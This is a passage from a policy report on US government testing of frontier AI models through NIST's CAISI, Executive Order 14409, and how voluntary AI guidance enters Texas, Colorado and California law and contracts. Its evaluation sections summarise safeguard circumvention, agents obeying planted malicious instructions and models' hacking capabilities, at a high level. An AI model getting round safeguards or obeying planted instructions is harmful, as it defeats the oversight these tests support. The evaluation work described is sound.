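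None of the three tasks measures whether a model is dangerous, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against assuming that a score will carry over to new data or tasks. The method matters more for safety than the results do, because Alder needs a neutral tester with secret data and one set of metrics to compare its model with Birch's. NIST posts the results of every system submitted, with the name of the organisation, so a company should not be able to enter and then hide a bad score, though it can still avoid embarrassment by not entering.

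### Who can afford to take part

Writing to NIST takes little effort. For the outline on testing, NIST accepted marked-up documents, lists of concerns, letters or any other format people found convenient. A small charity can manage that in an afternoon. Joining the consortium takes more work, because an organisation has to name every employee who takes part, and individuals cannot join on their own. Serving on an ISO committee takes the most, with meetings and redrafting over several years.

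If each of the six task groups announced in May took one person half a day a week, following all six would take three days of work a week. That is 6 per cent of all working time at a digital rights group with ten employees, and 0.03 per cent at Birch, which has 2,000. The digital rights group would probably follow one or two task groups and learn about the others from the published drafts, after most of the choices had been made.

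Companies also have more to gain. The law firm Pillsbury tells clients that institutions that engage early may help shape standards for AI agents before those standards affect procurement and supervision. Pillsbury sells advice on these matters, but its reasoning is sound.

This probably affects what NIST leaves out more than what it writes. NIST chooses topics for zero drafts partly from what people suggest and partly by whether a subject is mature enough for a standard. Both criteria favour subjects on which companies already agree, such as how to document a model. A shared limit on how much help a model may give with a nerve agent would fail both, because it could prevent a developer from releasing a model and experts still disagree about how to measure the help.

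Companies do not all want the same thing, however. Banks and manufacturers in the consortium buy AI as well as build it, and a bank that has to answer to a regulator has good reason to want fuller documentation and harder tests from Alder than Alder would choose. Unlike most charities, these banks and manufacturers have the staff to argue for what they want.

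## How NIST tests unreleased AI models under agreements with developers

Companies in NIST's consortium help to write its test methods. Five developers have also agreed to let NIST's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It cannot stop a release, and it publishes few of its results. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has had a larger role than CAISI in deciding which models are dangerously capable at hacking.

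### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal. A few days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The institute could not enforce that requirement or demand a model to test, so it depended on companies' consent from the start. No law has ever established the institute, so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the Commerce Department could decide whether to keep it.

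When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, he also changed its job. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI became the industry's main federal contact for testing. Lutnick told it to concentrate on risks it could demonstrate, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American models with those of rival countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal policy as a whole appears to have shifted from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

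The testing changed little when the institute was renamed, because the institute had already been looking mainly for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. The comparisons with China are the clearest addition.

### The agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, their agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but included no provision for making the results public. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new versions memoranda of understanding. These usually record what two parties intend to do, and courts rarely enforce them.

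Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview probably influenced the timing. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it to only about 40 organisations.

The five signatories include most of the leading American developers but not Meta or Amazon. NIST has not published the agreements, so outsiders don't know how long before a release CAISI gets a model, or what a company has to do about a serious finding. Since the agreements are voluntary, they presumably don't require a company to act on such a finding.

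### One test from start to finish

Suppose that Birch, one of the two invented developers, has signed an agreement and plans to release a model next month. Judging by what NIST and CAISI have published, the test would go roughly like this:

1. Birch gives CAISI's staff access to the model, probably through the kind of online connection that its business customers use. CAISI tested released models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. Birch does not have to hand over the model itself.
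2. Birch supplies a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, as developers frequently do, along with the version it plans to sell.
3. CAISI tests what the model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. It also measures general ability in software, science and mathematics.
4. Experts from other agencies join in. They belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which CAISI convenes. A weapons specialist at the Department of Energy can judge answers that nobody at NIST is qualified to mark.
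5. Some of the work may take place on classified systems, because a good question about nuclear weapons can itself be secret.
6. CAISI tells Birch what it found. Birch decides what to fix, and CAISI may test the model again.
7. Birch releases the model when it chooses. CAISI can go on testing it afterwards.

CAISI learns different things from the two versions in the second step. If the ordinary version of Birch's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, CAISI learns that the safeguard works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. The unprotected version shows what a thief or a user who got past the safeguards could do with the model, while the ordinary version shows what other customers can do.

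The third step is hardest when the model works as an agent. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, points out in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch such a mistake, someone has to examine every step, which takes far longer than checking the final result.

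### The first joint tests, and what companies fixed

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. On the American institute's set of public hacking challenges, Claude solved 32.5 per cent and o1 solved 45 per cent. The best comparison model solved 35 per cent in both tests.

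Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the institutes published the design and results of a test on a named American model, which has since become rare. Both reports came out after the models did, however, so customers could not use them to decide whether to wait.

Given enough time, testers in both countries have usually found ways around a model's safeguards, and two developers say they have fixed flaws the testers found. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a customer's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that findings from the two institutes had led it to repair weaknesses in its filters and change how the filters were built.

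These are the companies' own accounts, but they are better evidence than most of what companies tell the OECD or PAI. OpenAI described a specific fault and how soon it was fixed, and the company had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Customers were already using ChatGPT Agent, so the episode also shows that testing is useful after release.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, or to publish the results. Most of its public evaluations therefore concern Chinese models. The first of these, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), covered several DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In December 2025 NIST published results on how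 often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A government can reasonably measure this, though it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of its method. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose them before seeing the results, so it could not pick those on which the Chinese model did badly. One was PortBench, a secret test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language.

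CAISI then combined the scores using a technique that examiners developed for comparing students. Each model has an ability, a, and each task has a difficulty, d. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

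GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put the model much closer to the frontier, level with models only two months old.

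In July 2026 came CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer. The report also contains scores for American models. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | No result | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
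| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The four models score nearly the same on the last two tests. Developers may have trained on the questions, which are public, or the questions may be too easy for all four models. Either way, a government that relied on these tests would conclude that the Chinese and American models were about equal.

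GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking the gap was four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, before measuring these abilities. This is reasonable for comparing what the models can do, but it understates the danger of GLM-5.2 to the public. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, while most users of GPT-5.5 can't, so a criminal might get more help from the weaker model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions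 about biology more often than the American models did.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make downloadable by the 27th. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies judged that, if someone directed it to attack and gave it a way in, Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself.

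CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, which is a reason to distrust these reports. However, some of its published findings favor Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack agents based on GLM-5.2. CAISI also reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to check that it had set up their models properly. The British results make a large bias in the hacking scores unlikely, although the two institutes work together closely. Bias is more likely in CAISI's choice of which models to report on, since it has not published a comparable report on an American model in 2026.

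### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies other than NIST the lead in testing for hacking. He had been due to sign a broader draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

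Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design two things. The first was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed it. The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can:

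- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

The partners, which might include banks or power companies, get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the model. The order also says that this part does not authorise any requirement for a licence or approval before release.

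CAISI's part in the order is small. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, among other officials, but the order does not mention CAISI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluations before release. That overlooks CAISI's agreements with five developers, including three agreements that were less than a month old.

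CAISI still matters because the order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI can test such a model if the developer has signed an agreement with it.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by their August deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Wang reported that the White House had not said when companies would start using it. The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

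There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as Scale AI does with DualChem, and some of them might also help an attacker. It is harder to see why the rules for taking part must also be secret. A developer can ask whether its own model is covered, but customers and rivals cannot find out which models the government has tested, or against what threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres which work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and do not take money from AI developers. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This second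 proposal seems more urgent, because early access to the best model is worth a lot of money and no public rules govern who gets it.

Reactions to the order differed. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, called the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" but worried more about what companies do with powerful models internally. He said Anthropic's staff were using Mythos about a month before the government knew of it. A test before release comes too late to cover that internal use. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the order was a mistaken step toward licensing.

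### Who can delay a release

Ball's worry looked more reasonable ten days later, on 12 June, when Lutnick used a different power to order Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might get hold of the models and that somebody might use them for cyberattacks.

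Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. The ban would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 had been on general release for about a week.

Cyber Daily reports that Anthropic said the government had told it of only one possible way around the safeguards and had given only verbal evidence. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process based on technical facts.

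The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained blocked even though it had more safeguards, apparently because Anthropic had made it so widely available. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of broad access. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. CAISI may have helped with that evaluation, but Lutnick did not name it as the reason. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July.

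If Birch wanted to release a model in late 2026, the powers at the federal level would be roughly these:

| | Power over the release |
|---|---|
| Birch | Can delay or cancel it |
| CAISI | None; it can tell Birch and other agencies what it found |
| NSA director | Decides whether the model is "covered", but cannot block it |
| Commerce Department | Can impose export controls, which may force Birch to withdraw the model entirely |
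| Congress | Could require tests or approval by law, but has not done so |

Trump's promise not to require licences applied only to the testing part of his order and did not change existing export law, so it did not prevent any of this. For about two weeks, Anthropic in effect needed the government's permission to sell its best models.

Shortly after the government switched off Anthropic's main product, the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The promise was legally voluntary, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have liked the risk of another shutdown.

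### Missing results and missing directors

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that publishing results helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

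CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was not complete at that point. The Associated Press reports that by November it had stopped publishing its research. Its own results on named models no longer appear, but it still issues guidance on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a user. Its partners can also publish. Scale AI released the results of its DualChem chemistry test in October, and FedScoop reports that models got about half of the questions right and the best about two-thirds.

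This limits how much the tests can reduce the competitive pressure on developers to skip their own. If CAISI tells only Birch and other agencies what it found, Alder learns nothing and is as likely to skip its own tests as before. CAISI could largely solve this by publishing a list of the models it has tested, the subjects it covered and an overall result, while keeping the details of any weakness secret. The 2024 reports show that this is possible.

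CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started on a Monday in April 2026 and had left by Thursday. *The Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that the White House forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Since then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run CAISI.

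Burns's appointment raised a legitimate concern because a former Anthropic employee would have had access to its rivals' unreleased models. But the government could have dealt with that before hiring him, for instance by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them. Few of them will want to apply if having worked for a particular company can end their appointment in four days.

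The line of command is also uncertain. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none comes from the Commerce Department, which is responsible for CAISI.

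Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. CAISI has no law to protect its independence and no permanent director to argue for it, so it would find it hard to refuse a request to change a result.

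### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of the present system can point out that it is already in use. The government signed agreements with three more developers in May without waiting for Congress, which has considered mandatory tests but not passed them. NIST also says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A law written in 2024 that listed the necessary tests would probably not have covered agents well enough.

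Willing companies may also give better access than reluctant ones. A developer under a legal order could supply only what the law required and have its lawyers answer every question. Under the agreements, developers have handed over versions of their models without safeguards, which they might otherwise fight to keep from the government. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent shows that a company can act on a finding even when nobody can force it to.

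The main argument against voluntary testing is that the companies most in need of it can decline. The Congressional Research Service identifies the same weakness in Trump's order, and adds that the criteria may be too narrow and the 30 days too short. Developers who take part may have to answer probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and the government would then hold sensitive details that foreign spies would want to steal.

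Private evaluators could do some of this testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted independent testing firms, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role that leaves for the government. The best argument for a government role is that CAISI can draw on classified knowledge and does not depend on developers for revenue. Both a private firm and CAISI, whose agreements are voluntary, may lose access to a developer's next model after a harsh evaluation, but the loss would not put CAISI out of business.

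Voluntary testing seems to find flaws fairly well but does little to reassure outsiders. Congress could make it more reassuring by giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, a larger budget and a duty to publish, without forcing companies to submit their models.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

The most serious proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Transformer reports that it would formally authorise CAISI with $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

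CAISI would also license independent auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one to audit it regularly. The auditors would judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and whether it followed its own rules. This goes further than any of CAISI's present agreements, because a developer could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by declining to sign. The June draft did not oblige developers to follow an auditor's recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version she planned to introduce would.

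In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Some supporters of AI safety think this gives up too much, since states have passed rules for frontier developers and Congress has not. Others think building up a competent federal body is urgent enough to justify the concession.

Transformer wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to get far, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the November elections and Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical. The elections are now over, but that removes only the first obstacle. Even if the bill passed, it would only authorise $100 million for CAISI, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

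## How voluntary guidance enters laws, procurement and contracts

Congress has not required any company to follow NIST's guidance on AI, but a company can still be bound by it. A state can name the guidance in a statute, a customer can put it in a contract, or the company can publicly promise to follow it and face a penalty for breaking the promise. Statutes get most of the attention but have so far done less than one might expect. Texas offers a small reward for following the guidance, and Colorado repealed a larger one before it took effect. Contracts probably bind more companies, though outsiders can rarely read them.

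### The safe harbour in Texas

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it followed a named framework or standard. Texas has had one since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a court may not find a company liable if the company discovers its own violation in one of these ways:

1. somebody who believes there is a violation tells it;
2. it tests the system, for instance by red teaming;
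3. it follows guidelines from a state agency;
4. it carries out an internal review, and it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or follows another recognised framework.

NIST's text therefore matters only for the fourth. Suppose a manager at Cedar, the invented company whose software ranks job applicants, adds a rule that pushes down applicants over 50 because an employer asked for it. If Cedar's lawyers find the rule while reviewing old product decisions, Cedar escapes liability if it has substantially followed the profile. If its engineers had found the rule by testing the software instead, Cedar would have had the same protection whether or not it had followed the profile.

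The protection is also worth little because the act creates little liability. Most of its bans apply only to companies that intend harm. If Cedar's software had learned from its training data to rank older people lower, and nobody at Cedar wanted that, the unequal results alone would not prove a violation. An earlier bill, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies), would have required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. A safe harbour would have been far more valuable under that bill. Under the act that passed, only the attorney general can sue, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty for a violation that the company could have fixed is at most $12,000, plus more for each day that it continues. The maximum for a violation that cannot be fixed is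 $200,000.

It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means for a document made up of suggestions. A court would have to decide, and a company with good records would be in the best position to persuade it. The words "most recent version" also allow NIST to change the standard without a vote in the Texas legislature. If NIST removes misinformation from the profile, as the Trump administration's instructions imply, companies in Texas will no longer need to consider it.

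Democrats won the Texas attorney general's office in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so enforcement may soon change.

### What became of Colorado's defence

Colorado's 2024 act went much further than the Texas one. It required reasonable care to prevent AI discrimination, even if unintentional, in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Cedar's accidental bias against older applicants could have violated this law.

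The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave Cedar a defence if it met two conditions. It had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an equivalent framework. Because the act used "and", a company that relied on those two texts apparently needed both, although lawyers often describe the requirement as NIST *or* ISO. Cedar would also have had to prove that it met both conditions. The defence gave companies of any size a good reason to adopt the AI RMF.

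Colorado replaced the act before the defence could protect anyone. Legislators first postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. On 9 April xAI sued to block it on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department soon joined the suit on xAI's side. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state to pause enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

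The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) names neither NIST nor ISO and has no defence for companies that follow a framework. It mostly requires companies to tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, and offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, advises clients to keep any testing programme they built to earn the old defence because it is "still sound governance", although "the statute no longer rewards it".

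The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may begin later. Colorado adopted final rules in November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

### What California makes developers promise

California's SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to write rules for themselves and obey them. It applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each such company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company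 approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

The law does not name NIST or ISO or require anyone to adopt a standard. But suppose Alder writes in its framework that it follows NIST's draft guidance on misuse and will not release a model until its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Alder has then made voluntary guidance legally binding on itself, and it would break California law if it released a model without checking that the safeguards were sufficient. If Birch writes that it "considers relevant standards as appropriate", it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers the same reason to be vague as the OECD's questionnaire does.

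California's law has two advantages over the questionnaire. It prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, but a stronger penalty than removal from an OECD web page. Alder can still change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

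A separate part of the act provides the most direct route from guidance to law in any of these statutes. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may designate a federal guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. If it does, failing to meet the guidance "shall constitute a violation of this chapter". NIST could in principle write such a document, but its ten practices on agent incidents would qualify only if they set reporting standards at least as strict as California's.

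SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), New York has a similar law, and Illinois passed one in July 2026 that adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Those audits may do more for standards than California's wording does, because auditors need criteria to check companies against.

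| Law | Use of outside frameworks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, H.B. 149 | Following NIST's profile or another recognised framework gives some protection | In force |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Following the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent, was part of a defence | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None named | Applies from January 2027; enforcement on hold |
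| California, SB 53 | Large developers must describe how they incorporate standards | In force |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could change all of this by passing a law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that a law like Colorado's may already conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission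 can cancel a state's law.

The federal pressure may have worked anyway. Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The pressure was only part of the reason, since businesses in Colorado had been asking for changes for two years, but it probably made the act harder to defend. When Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he attached a statement saying that if federal law eventually forbids states from enforcing AI rules, he will tell state agencies to do what is necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

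The White House sent Congress an outline for a law in March 2026. The law would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when others misuse their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), a law professor said such a law could override parts of Texas's act and leave others in force.

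The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, after their June draft on CAISI. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are roughly the subjects of SB 53. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text is not yet public. Democrats are about to control both houses, so the revised version looks more likely than the original, though someone would still have to decide which state laws are stricter.

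Companies have a reasonable complaint about state AI laws. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said that states could define AI products differently and leave businesses unsure which rules apply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

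### How the OECD's definition spread

On definitions, at least, the states have had help. The OECD wrote a definition of an AI system for its 2019 recommendation and revised it in November 2023. Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have copied it, often with small changes:

| Text | Aims of the system | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
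| US AI initiative act, 2020 | "human-defined objectives" | The same |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same |
| Texas, 2025 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | The same |
| California, SB 53, 2025 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same |

The change in 2023 was sensible. "Human-defined" was a poor fit for chatbots because nobody writes out most of the objectives they learn in training, and the 2019 wording did not mention content such as text or images. The word "infers" is meant to separate AI from software that only follows rules its programmers wrote.

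The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques, which would have needed regular updating. Negotiators dropped the list and adopted wording close to the OECD's, and the preamble to the final act says the definition should align with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI uses almost the same wording.

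NIST's AI RMF adapts the OECD's 2019 definition and one from ISO, describing AI as an "engineered or machine-based system". California's SB 53 uses the same phrase, followed by the OECD's newer wording. The National Law Review noted that Colorado's 2024 definition was also similar to NIST's.

With a common definition, a company such as Dogwood, the invented online shop, has to ask only once whether its chatbot is an AI system. The definition helps less in working out what Dogwood must then do, because it is so broad that every legislature narrows it in its own way. The EU narrows it by how risky a use is, and California by computing power and revenue. Colorado has since dropped the definition, and its new law instead covers "automated decision-making technology" and expressly excludes calculators and spell-checkers.

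### Procurement and contracts

Buyers can require AI vendors to follow guidance that the law leaves optional. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) lists procurement as one way expectations for AI are becoming firmer while Congress debates. The White House's outline would let states decide how they buy AI for their own use, so they could still set requirements through procurement even if Congress overrode their other laws.

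Cybersecurity is the best guide to how voluntary guidance becomes binding. NIST publishes a list of security requirements, Special Publication 800-171, for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive government information. The list isn't binding by itself, but a standard clause in Pentagon contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, provides that a contractor's computer system "shall be subject to the security requirements in" that publication. Contractors must also put the clause in many of their subcontracts, so a small firm can be required to follow NIST's list even if it has never dealt with the government.

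Ignoring the duty can be expensive. MORSE, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon in 2021 that it scored 104 out of a possible 110 against NIST's list. A consultant later put the score at minus 142. In 2025 MORSE agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government. The case also shows the weakness of self-assessment, and the Pentagon has since begun to bring in outside assessors for many contractors.

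No equivalent federal clause appears to make the AI RMF compulsory. President Biden's budget office encouraged agencies to use the framework when managing their own AI, but President Trump's budget office replaced that policy in April 2025. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, building on its cybersecurity rules, and to put them into contracts. That may produce the first equivalent, though it would cover security and not the wider risks that the AI RMF covers. In 2023, California's governor ordered state officials to draw on the AI RMF in their guidelines for buying generative AI.

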